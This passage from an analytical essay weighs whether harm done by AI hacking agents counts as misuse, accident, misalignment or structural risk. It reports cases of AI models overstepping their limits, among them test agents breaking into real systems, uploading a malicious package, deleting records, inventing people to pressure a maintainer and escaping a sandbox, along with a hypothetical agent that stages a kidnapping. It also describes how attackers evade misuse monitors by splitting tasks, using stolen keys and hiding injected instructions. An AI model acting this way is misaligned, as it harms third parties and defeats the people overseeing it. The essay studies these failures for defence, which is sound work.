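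The consistency of these labels is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer finds such operations by looking for customers who break its terms of use, so everything it finds is a customer's violation. The label also puts the fault with the customer rather than the product, which gives the developer a commercial reason to prefer it. Li and colleagues count an agent that carries out a harmful request to satisfy the user as an example of goal misalignment too, so the same attack could appear under both misuse and goal misalignment.

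Anthropic's analysts have found that a description of what a person asked for can leave out what made an operation dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. The analysts matched the users' activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The group behind the espionage campaign scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques and several low-risk users used more.

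The group stood out because it used an agent to link the techniques into one operation and decide what to do next, which the catalogue has no entry for. Guru and colleagues also chose a scoring formula that does not require harmful intent. A beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with an agent still receives a score, because the model has made an attack easier. So even in a company's misuse programme, intent is only one of the things analysts measure.

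The countermeasures are better evidence for the misuse view than the labels are. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs automatic classifiers alongside them, and looks for abuse afterwards so it can disrupt the people responsible. Developers also close accounts and increasingly reserve the strongest hacking abilities for people they have vetted. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced one such scheme in February. Biometric Update reports that individual applicants must pass government ID and other identity checks, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Anthropic has a similar programme for people who defend computer systems.

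Vetting users makes sense only if their purpose matters. Searching a bank's network for weaknesses is a useful service if the bank ordered it, but a crime if a thief did. The agent might take identical steps in both cases, so a developer has to know something about the user to tell the cases apart.

### Single requests and whole operations

Refusals and filters usually apply to one request at a time, which works better for a chatbot than for a long operation. The attackers in the espionage campaign used software that divided the work into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate and hid the purpose of the whole. They also falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

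*PsychoPass* (2026), a study of conversations in which an attacker gradually leads a model towards harmful content, found the same weakness in a widely used content filter. The filter did no better than chance when the researchers withheld the final turns, where openly harmful material was most likely to appear. *PsychoPass* attributes this to the fact that such filters are designed to detect harm and not intent. The researchers tried only one method of attack, but that distinction is a problem for safeguards that are supposed to identify people with bad intentions.

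Agents make the problem worse because very little of what a safeguard could examine comes from the person whose intent is in question. Most of it comes from the agent and its surroundings.

Defenders of the misuse approach reply that a developer can examine a whole session or an account's full history instead of judging each request alone. The espionage campaign partly supports this. Claude accepted the false pretext long enough for the group to launch its attacks, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation.

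In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much the wider view helps monitors, separate AI systems that read an agent's exchanges and flag harmful ones. In some of the roughly 6,200 transcripts, a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. With false alarms limited to at most one in ten harmless conversations, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78 per cent of the harmful ones, while a monitor also given everything before it caught 96 per cent.

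Timing the alarms was harder. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent had first committed itself to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the user's goal. The best monitor did this in only half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all of the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm can still stop an attack, but it is based on behaviour that an innocent user might also have produced.

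False alarms matter a lot because most users are innocent. If one in every thousand conversations is malicious, a monitor with the better of those two results would catch about 960 of the 1,000 malicious conversations in a million, but could also flag nearly 100,000 harmless ones. A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging, but would then miss more attacks. OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate work.

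The results also come from artificial conditions, since a single model wrote the agents' side of every transcript and simulated the tools. Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score does not show that a monitor would withstand someone deliberately trying to defeat it, as a capable criminal would.

Monitoring accounts also requires the developer to know which activity belongs to the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring can stop a divided task when the service can group one attacker's requests, but not reliably when it cannot. This makes dependable identity checks more important. Anthropic has found that some attackers run their agents on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appears to be the customer's. One campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. An attacker who runs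 a downloaded model has no account for the developer to monitor.

Developers are moving towards judging operations as a whole. OpenAI improved how well Astra's safeguards use context from several conversations, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing ways to recognise an agent carrying out many steps on its own. These efforts support the reply that misuse safeguards can adapt to agents. They also require developers to look closely at the steps an agent takes on its own, which the misuse view treats as irrelevant to the classification.

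Another result from Pramod and colleagues complicates DeepMind's reason for sorting by intent. They also tested conversations in which the user was innocent but an outsider had hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in material it read, such as an email. A monitor that judged the overall purpose of the tasks recognised these cases barely better than chance. When the monitor judged the agent's current action instead, it caught nearly all of them and did almost as well as before on the divided tasks. Pramod and colleagues argue that monitors should watch the agent's actions whatever the source of the danger, including the agent itself, though they did not test that last case. If they are right, developers could use much the same monitor to catch a bad person or a bad model, though they may need different measures to deter the person and correct the model.

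## The case for calling it an accident or misalignment

Pramod and colleagues suggest that developers can use much the same monitor to catch a bad person or a bad model. If so, the operator's purpose may matter less than the misuse view implies. On a rival view, when an agent's own choices cause harm, the label should depend on what the agent did rather than on what the operator wanted. The clinic's closure in the payroll case would then be an accident, or misalignment if the agent knew what it was doing, even though the man who started the agent was a thief.

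Supporters of this view argue that arresting the thief does not change the model. Another operator, perhaps an honest one, can run the same model, and it will be just as likely to shut down a machine that other people depend on. If the case is recorded only as theft, the developer may never learn that the model needs repair.

### Whether anybody wanted the outcome

The best-known test for an accident comes from a comment on Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger objected to sorting existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse, partly because he thought the word "accident" excused developers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in defense of the distinction, asking whether, if an AGI kills everyone, the people who turned it on wanted that to happen. Byrnes found the question useful because newcomers tended to assume, even after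 many corrections, that anyone worried about extinction must be imagining a villain who wanted it.

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished accidents from misuse by what the developers intended. But he also classed the result as an accident if someone tried to become a dictator with the help of an AI system and could not make the system pursue that goal. He reasoned that a person's plans for an AI make no difference if the person is completely unable to carry them out, so events would unfold much as they would in any other accident.

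Byrnes and Bensinger were thinking of a team that builds an AGI and switches it on, so the operator and the developer were the same people. In the Cairn campaign, the operator was the hacker, who wanted the break-ins, while the developers were the companies that trained the models, which presumably did not want them. If the developer's wishes determined the classification, every crime committed with a commercial model would count as an accident, which neither man was arguing for. For agents that criminals rent or download, it makes more sense to classify the harm by what the operator wanted.

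Byrnes's question then has a separate answer for each harm. The theft is misuse because the payroll thief wanted the wages, but the clinic's closure is an accident because he did not want the clinic to close. Bensinger's rule doesn't make the theft an accident too, because the thief got what he wanted. As far as anyone knows, the same is true of the recorded campaigns, since the operators wanted break-ins and the agents carried them out. The case for calling the harm an accident is much stronger for an attack's side effects than for the attack itself.

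The question also does not distinguish indifference from ignorance. A thief who knew about the clinic and did not care would still not have wanted it to close. Krueger asked Bensinger whether intending an outcome meant seeking it or merely being able to predict it, and told Byrnes that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He would not necessarily use either word if two countries each asked an AGI to win a war and everyone died in the crossfire.

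### A kidnapping that nobody ordered

In 2023, the risk researcher David Manheim tested the boundary with four invented cases set in 2028. In one, a financial firm tells a model to trade using only the funds it has been given. The model has access to the firm's data and discovers that some of the most profitable strategies involve trading ahead of customers or using inside information. Human reviewers check for obvious illegality and find none. Manheim considered the case closer to a badly specified goal than to autonomy, and almost certainly negligence by the firm.

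In another case, a laboratory team testing a model asks it to build an autonomous version of itself. It copies itself out of the laboratory unnoticed. Because it has read that autonomous AI is unwise and mostly illegal, it concludes that it must be malevolent and starts hiding and gathering resources. In a further case, developers instruct a system to become self-aware and choose its own goals, and it comes to control nearly all the world's capital. Manheim counted neither outcome as a clear accident, because both systems were following instructions.

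The remaining case is the closest to an agent with a criminal operator. A terrorist group or hostile state wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It tells an agent to make a plan and present it before carrying it out. The agent proposes to kidnap an official but is unsure whether this will work, so it arranges a trial run. It forges emails to lure an arbitrarily chosen person to a meeting, hires a cab company, and tells the contractors they are helping with a surprise birthday party. They lock the person in a rented room. The agent reports that the plan is feasible, but the group decides it is too risky, shuts the machine down and erases the logs. This leaves the victim without food or water, and even the group doesn't know about it.

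Manheim called this "an accident during misuse". The group was malicious, but the specific actions were the agent's own. He compared the agent to an over-enthusiastic underling, and pointed out that people want assistants to show this sort of initiative. If the agent had really been organising a birthday party, its cover story and its arrangements with the contractors might have looked clever.

The abduction is an accident by Byrnes's test, since the group had asked only for a plan and did not want a stranger locked in a room. The case for an accident is weaker if judged by foreseeability. The group could not have predicted the victim or the date, but people who commission a blackmail plot and demand secrecy have some reason to expect that somebody will get hurt. The group also contributed directly to the worst of the harm by erasing the only record of where the victim was.

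The birthday party is a problem for the view that the system's conduct alone should settle the label. Hiring a cab under a cover story can be harmless, or it can be part of a kidnapping. The agent's conduct is bad here because it had a stranger locked up, which a surprise party doesn't require. Anyone who labels the harm by conduct therefore has to consider what the agent knew about the people affected, as well as what it did.

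Manheim did not think his cases proved the accident view as a whole. He argued that autonomy comes in degrees and that asking whether a system is truly autonomous is mostly a distraction from the question of whether a risk is "actually" misuse. Ordinary carelessness and known faults in AI systems were enough to cause all four disasters.

### Tests that turned into real attacks

In 2026 Anthropic changed its classification of several incidents, although the operator's wishes had not changed. The company tests its models on hacking exercises before release. In four cases a configuration error left Claude models connected to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter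 a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

On 30 July Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. The company withdrew that explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which attributed the attacks to two forms of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

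Anthropic had changed its mind after studying the models' behaviour more closely. Investigators re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and added clues that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Anthropic wanted the same behaviour from both models, so its intentions cannot explain why they responded differently.

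A similar reassessment followed tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

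AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs it had misconfigured the task, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task within them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) treated the behaviour as partly a failure of alignment, which the institute defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given.

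The advice in the accompanying technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, fits the accident or misalignment view. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation.

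These operators had all asked their agents to hack, but only a practice target, and had removed safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. Anthropic also found that its models pursued only the exercise they had been set. The incidents are therefore evidence that agents can go far beyond a task, but not that they had adopted harmful goals of their own. An agent that shuts down a clinic's computer to hide a theft is also going beyond its task.

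There is some evidence that developers can reduce this behaviour. In a simulated version of one such task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict conduct outside a simulation. It also found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth. Developers build such filters to prevent misuse, but the filters can also stop an agent whose operator means no harm.

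### Where DeepMind's definitions overlap

If a criminal orders a theft and the agent knowingly carries it out, the case seems to be both misuse and misalignment under Google DeepMind's short definitions, because both definitions cover harm that goes against the developer's intent.

Later in their paper, Shah and colleagues add to their definition the condition that the harm must have "intrinsic reasons", found in the system or its training, that the designers would not endorse. A fact that nobody gave the system is an extrinsic reason. For example, a joke may be cruel because of a funeral that the system was not told about.

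Under the fuller definition, knowingly obeying a criminal counts as both misuse and misalignment. The criminal's instruction comes from outside the system, but the agent has received it, so it is not a missing fact like the funeral. The instruction leads to a theft only because the model is disposed to obey it, and the designers would probably not endorse that disposition. Shah and colleagues describe a typical policy as one in which the AI follows a user's instructions unless doing so breaks another part of the policy, and a ban on helping thieves would be such a part.

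The answer changes if the criminal deceives the agent. The espionage group told Claude that it was testing defences for security firms. If an agent cannot see through such a story, the reason for the harm is extrinsic, because the agent does not know that the network's owners never agreed to a test. The case is then misuse alone, and not a mistake in DeepMind's sense, because the user intended the harm.

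An agent that overlooks clear signs of a lie is harder to excuse. Shah and colleagues imagine a trading system whose training punished fraud that was caught and rewarded fraud that wasn't. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, but Shah and colleagues would still call it misaligned because the belief came from its training. Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning suggests that training could similarly lead a model to believe a criminal's cover story. One would have to examine what Claude had seen before it acted to know whether it was deceived or too easily persuaded.

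Shah and colleagues also explain that, for a given set of inputs, an investigator can assess misalignment by examining the model alone but needs to know about the wider setting to assess misuse. Someone with the model and a complete log could therefore find misalignment without knowing who the operator was, but to find misuse they would have to learn what the operator wanted and whether the victim had agreed.

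In practice, the paper leans towards classifying harm done by an obedient agent as misuse. In its misalignment area, the AI is the adversary, but an agent that only does what a thief asks has no hostile plan of its own. Shah and colleagues also discuss training models to refuse harmful requests as a defence against misuse. Their example of a case that mixes misuse and misalignment is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory, whereas a criminal who uses an agent is the one recruiting the AI.

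The definitions also do not cover some cases, such as the extortion model that criminals train for themselves. It falls outside DeepMind's definition of misuse, and it is not misaligned if it does as they ask. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are not exhaustive.

### If alignment means obedience

Many writers measure alignment against the operator's wishes instead. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is "trying to do" what the operator wants. Christiano compares it to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. An assistant who misunderstands and buys apples the employer doesn't want is still aligned, because they were trying to do what the employer wanted. Under this definition, an aligned AI can even make moral errors.

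By this definition, the agent that steals the payroll is aligned, and an agent that recognises the theft and refuses is misaligned with its operator. The clinic's closure may not count as misalignment either, if the agent thought the man would approve of the shutdown. The same may be true of Manheim's trial kidnapping, since the agent was testing a plan for the people who had asked for it. Both could still be accidents by Byrnes's test, so an event can be an accident without being misalignment. Anyone who uses the two terms interchangeably has to say whose wishes count.

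| What the agent does | Misuse (DeepMind) | Misaligned with the developer's intent | Misaligned with the operator's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that an order is criminal and obeys | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obeys after a convincing lie | Yes | No | No |
| Recognises the crime and refuses | Attempted only | No | Yes |
| Knowingly harms a bystander whom the operator wanted left alone | For the crime, but not for the extra harm | Yes | Yes |
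| Obeys criminals who trained the model themselves | No | No | No |

Christiano deliberately defined alignment narrowly, to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. The definition is useful for research on the first problem, but it is a poor guide to classifying crimes, because the agent that serves a criminal best counts as aligned.

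### The trade-off between obedience and refusal

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether making AI more obedient also makes misuse more likely. They write about AGI, which they define as AI superior to people in virtually all cognitive abilities, and by "aligned" they roughly mean that it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one might help a small group of people do the same. The philosophers expect that current systems may have a milder version of the problem.

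The simplest argument for a trade-off comes from the philosopher Simon Friederich. A completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, so malicious operators can use it for anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the system follows. If it were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, it could not ignore any of their interests. Alignment can also be partial, or fixed to the goals people have now. An AI that keeps up with its operator's changing wishes is more useful for a long criminal plan than one that does not. They conclude that whether the trade-off exists depends on how developers actually align their models, not on the definition of alignment.

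There they find that a trade-off is likely. Developers commonly train models on human ratings to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including people with dangerous aims, and only the training for harmlessness counters this. Attackers exploit the conflict between these aims, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Without any alignment training, a model would be too unpredictable to carry out a complicated crime. The danger comes from a model that follows instructions well enough to finish the job but does not reliably refuse harmful ones.

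Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. But an AI that resists its users may be less useful to them, and its resistance may conflict with corrigibility, the safety aim of keeping a system open to correction after it is built. A developer who chose an AI's goals badly may be unable to fix them unless they can be replaced, but a criminal who gains control of the AI could then replace them too.

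They see more promise in robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs. Such research could make models harder to trick without giving anyone a new way to steer them, although a perfectly robust model with bad goals would also be hard to redirect. They admit that their conclusions are speculative and rest on a small selection of techniques. Their argument is still a good reason not to assume that a more aligned model is safer when the operator may be a criminal.

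### Blame for an accident

Calling a harm an accident seems to excuse the operator. The payroll thief knew that he could not predict what his agent would do, but he released it anyway and left it running while he slept. It would be strange if he were less to blame because he had not meant to close a clinic.

In the comments on Krueger's post, Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. A presidential commission called what happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant an accident and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, made the same point about the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Byrnes also imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. An operator who lets an unpredictable agent loose on other people's computers is in a similar position.

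However, another commenter, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Byrnes conceded that a child who says they broke a vase by accident is asking to be blamed less than if they had done it deliberately, and sometimes not at all.

Replacing "accident" with a word for a person's state of mind also causes problems. When someone suggested "recklessness", Bensinger objected that developers would examine their own feelings, notice nothing reckless and conclude that the risk was low. He wanted them to look at the properties of the AI instead. This is a good argument for describing the agent's conduct separately from the operator's guilt. For example, a burglar who knocks over a candle and burns the house down has started the fire by accident, but most people would still blame him.

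## The case for calling it structural

People who call agent-run attacks structural want to explain why the attacks keep happening, which an individual attacker's guilt doesn't do. In their view, agents have become so cheap, capable and easy to obtain that somebody will use them to attack, and it hardly matters who. The Cairn hacker paid about $50 in model fees for each successful break-in. If that price is typical and a break-in usually earns much more, arresting one thief leaves the next with the same reason to try.

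The test for structural risk is to remove one operator or one model and ask whether the risk falls. If it stays about the same, the cause lies mainly in conditions that all the operators share.

### A testing tool that attackers adopted

On 26 July 2026, a programmer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Attackers were using it within weeks, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026).

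Attackers used ARTEX for different purposes. One, probably after money, broke into a South Korean finance company. Others searched GitHub, the site where programmers share code, for passwords and keys left there by mistake, and in one case an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in its attack on ConnectWise's cloud backup service. VAPOR PANDA, which the security company CrowdStrike links to China, used it against more than 200 organisations, most of them in government and defence, in 11 days.

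Zorz reports no connection between the thieves and the spies. Microsoft and CrowdStrike use different systems for naming groups, so the two Chinese groups may be less separate than they seem from their names.

The damage is uneven and partly uncertain. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also states that the ConnectWise breach enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts, but Zorz mentions only attempts to sign in to that many. Because some of those attempts may have failed, the figure is a better measure of the group's reach than of the harm.

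One ARTEX intrusion had no malicious operator. A security researcher was using ARTEX to measure how well agents hack, and one agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had taken. WorkOS admitted its own failings, cut its internally developed tools off from the internet, and began running ARTEX against its own systems to look for gaps.

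This case supports the structural view because the repairs at WorkOS had nothing to do with the researcher's motives. An internal tool that nobody can reach from the internet is safer from agents, whether a thief sent them or they strayed there on their own. The misuse view helps little here, since there was no malicious person to stop. Correcting the one model would have left the application open to agents running on other models.

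### Taking away an operator, a model or the program

If the police had arrested the South Korean attackers in time, 67,000 people would probably have kept their data private, but the other groups would have carried on. So the result of the test depends on whether we apply it to a particular harm or to the general level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked about the general level, and by their standard the ARTEX attacks look structural. Google DeepMind's narrower definition doesn't cover a deliberate theft, even if many other people are ready to commit one.

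Some evidence suggests that if one attacker is stopped, others are ready to act. In February 2026 the American authorities warned of a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Greig (2026) reported in *Google*, a story for the news site The Record, that Google saw one cluster of activity exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication and five more clusters within seven. Stopping any one cluster would have left five others active. An AI research agent had found the flaw, but Google did not say that the attackers used agents, so the episode shows more about how many attackers there are than about what agents have added.

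Agents may have increased the number of attackers. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such programs lower the skill an attacker needs, and the FBI believes that people with minimal expertise can now run complex operations against several targets at once. The named users offer limited support for this, because Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA look like experienced groups, and a person steered VAPOR PANDA's agents at key decisions. It is harder to establish whether many beginners have succeeded with ARTEX.

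Cheap agents also let a single operator do far more, as the Cairn campaign showed, and this counts against the structural view. If a few operators on that scale account for most attacks, arresting one of them could noticeably lower the risk, at least for a while. The result of the test therefore depends on whether agents have mainly increased the number of attackers or the output of each, and the evidence so far suggests they have done some of both.

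Removing a model seems to change less. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI lists Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among those it can use. On the attackers' copies that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The Flash models are capable and fairly cheap, and they showed no visible safeguards when the operator presented the work as penetration testing. If DeepSeek withdrew them, attackers could switch to the next best model. They might pay more or meet more refusals, so the risk could fall a little, but probably not for long.

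The same finding shows the limits of what one careful developer can achieve alone. If a model refuses an attack, the attacker can switch to one that doesn't. The refusal still helps, because it delays the attacker and may leave them with a weaker model. But a large reduction in harm would require most developers of capable models to refuse, including those whose customers want cheap, permissive models.

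Some attackers don't choose which model their agent runs on. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent that looks for AI services left open to the internet and runs on them. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes the advantages to the attackers: a stranger pays for the computing, the attackers stay anonymous, and no developer can close their account. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and came with about 74 tools for tasks such as stealing databases. But Symantec caught the agent with a decoy that never ran those tools, so the find is evidence of what the operators planned, not of what they achieved.

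Removing the program has been tried. After the reports of abuse, Autumn-27 denied any involvement and took ARTEX off public view on 8 October, but GitHub users had already made more than 12,000 copies. Translations, renamed versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation, and in early November researchers could find more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet. The FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher.

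The withdrawal did not end the supply. It may have slowed the spread, but a similar count from September would be needed to tell. The 1,600 consoles are also weak evidence of crime by themselves, because legitimate testers use the program too, and many people who copy code never run it.

Timing also matters, because a single decision can have a large effect before a tool spreads and hardly any afterwards. A condition that is structural in November may therefore have depended on one person's choice in July. If Autumn-27 had withdrawn the program on its first day, before anybody copied it, the South Korean attackers might have had to find something else. They would have had options, since Cairn was also free and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises defenders about a whole group of similar programs.

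### What a count of exploited flaws can support

Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, seems to measure the change directly. Google counted 22 in August 2026, well above the average of roughly six to eight a month in the previous three years. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

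But August was only one month, and the count doesn't show who was responsible. A flaw used against a single embassy adds as much to the total as one used against ten thousand shops. Investigators may also have got better at noticing exploited flaws. Even if agents had found all 22, the total would be the same whether two well-funded teams or fifty amateurs had run those agents, and the structural view predicts amateurs.

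*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group in late September, examined the first eight months of the year. Greig reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in that period, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". It suggested that they might be using AI to compare a program before and after a repair, which reveals what the repair fixed. If so, that would fit the structural account quite well, since anyone with a model can make the comparison.

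Other counts show less change or none. The security company Rapid7 found that disclosures of severe flaws had doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited fell slightly, to 40, according to Cyber Daily. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of the year, a steady number. VulnCheck also attributed an earlier jump in its figures, beginning in 2024, largely to changes in record-keeping. Several companies had started registering far more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the website software, and the number of recorded attacks on such flaws rose as a result.

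VulnCheck's best-known result is that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI. That rate, 1.3 per cent, is roughly the same as for all flaws, according to The Next Web. This is good evidence against the fear that each flaw an AI system finds will soon lead to an attack. It is less relevant to attack agents, because the data record who discovered a flaw and not who exploited it. The count leaves out agents that get in with a stolen password or through a hole that the owner never repaired. The data also end in June, before ARTEX existed.

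The only point most of these sources agree on is that attacks are getting faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that half of the flaws it tracked came under their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. Faster attacks put pressure on every defender, whoever the attacker is. But the argument that agents have made attacks likely, whoever operates them, rests more on the range of people found using ARTEX and Cairn than on any of the totals.

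### Krueger's argument that "accident" hides negligence

The structural view covers the people who build and release the technology as well as attackers. Krueger, an AI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2023. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, and compared it to climate change. He expected companies to release AI systems recklessly, without considering the harm to everyone else, as he thought they would with any such technology unless governments regulated it.

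In Krueger's view, neither "misuse" nor "accident" fits such a case. "Misuse" suggests that someone intends harm, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are only somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the outcome, but the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger's main complaint was that people used the two words as if together they covered every case.

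The alignment researcher John Wentworth, by contrast, associated "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, which is how he thought industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, who had pointed to the blame that Boeing received, thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If Shah is right, Krueger's preferred term, "structural", excuses developers more than "accident", the term he wanted to drop.

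Krueger granted that this was a good point, but still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that talk of accidents leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that will keep pushing developers towards less caution.

Part of this disagreement is about connotations, though Steven Byrnes admitted in the thread that he couldn't tell how much. Seb Farquhar, another commenter, thought Wentworth and Krueger could both be right, since Krueger was describing harm that is negligent but unintended and so falls between accident and misuse. Settling the wording would still leave the factual question of whether care by individual developers would be enough. The ARTEX attackers preferred a cheap model without visible safeguards, which suggests that it would not be enough as long as some developers take less care than others.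 Shah's warning still applies, though, because a developer that sells a capable model with weak safeguards has decided to do so, even if competition explains why.

Krueger's argument needs some adjustment to apply to crime. He was writing about human extinction, and he told another commenter to keep that separate from operators doing "unsavory things" with their AI. His premise that hardly anyone wants the outcome is plainly false of thieves, but it is more plausible for the other people whose decisions made the thefts possible. Autumn-27 stated that ARTEX was for authorised tests. The model developers presumably didn't want their products used for theft, and no company wants its neglected supplier portal to let a thief in. The FBI notes that ARTEX is especially good at finding systems like these, including old services and staff applications, which get less attention than a company's main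 products. In most months, companies save money by putting off work on them.

Calling the harm structural also changes the remedy. David Johnston pointed out in the same thread that solving the alignment problem seems to address accidents but not structural risk. To reduce structural risk, he thought it was more important to find out which actions are dangerous and stop people from taking them. A perfectly obedient model would still have been very useful to the South Korean attackers.

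### If every harm has structural causes

One objection is that almost any harm would count as structural. Burglary depends on the quality of locks, the price of crowbars and the number of people short of money, but people don't usually call it a structural harm. If all attacks run by agents are structural, the label does not distinguish one from another. It may also spread responsibility so widely that each party can blame the others.

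*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post from 2022, answers much of this objection by dropping the label. Its lead author and Whittlestone returned to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure as a perspective on any risk. By structural causes they meant incentives that make harmful actions more likely, even among competent people with good intentions. On this view, one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

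The answer to that question varies between cases, while the label did not. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign probably had a state sponsor, chosen targets and enough skill to build its own software. More expensive or scarcer agents would have slowed it down, but it would very likely have kept spying. The Cairn hacker attacked shops in bulk, and a much higher price per break-in, or fewer unpatched websites, might have made the attacks pointless. Both operations are misuse, but incentives appear to matter much more in the second. These judgements about what the operators would have done are uncertain, but an investigator could test them by tracking what attackers do when a model becomes more expensive or a common flaw disappears.

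The 2022 post still kept some categories. One covered risks from AI that have structural causes, such as when researchers seeking a reputation publish models that others can misuse. Another covered dangers that are not really about AI but that AI makes worse, for instance by making misinformation so easy to produce that people find it harder to trust what they read online. The post also accepted that the Uber crash could be called an accident that had structural causes too. A reader objected that the engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would make the car less safe, and had put looking good ahead of safety.

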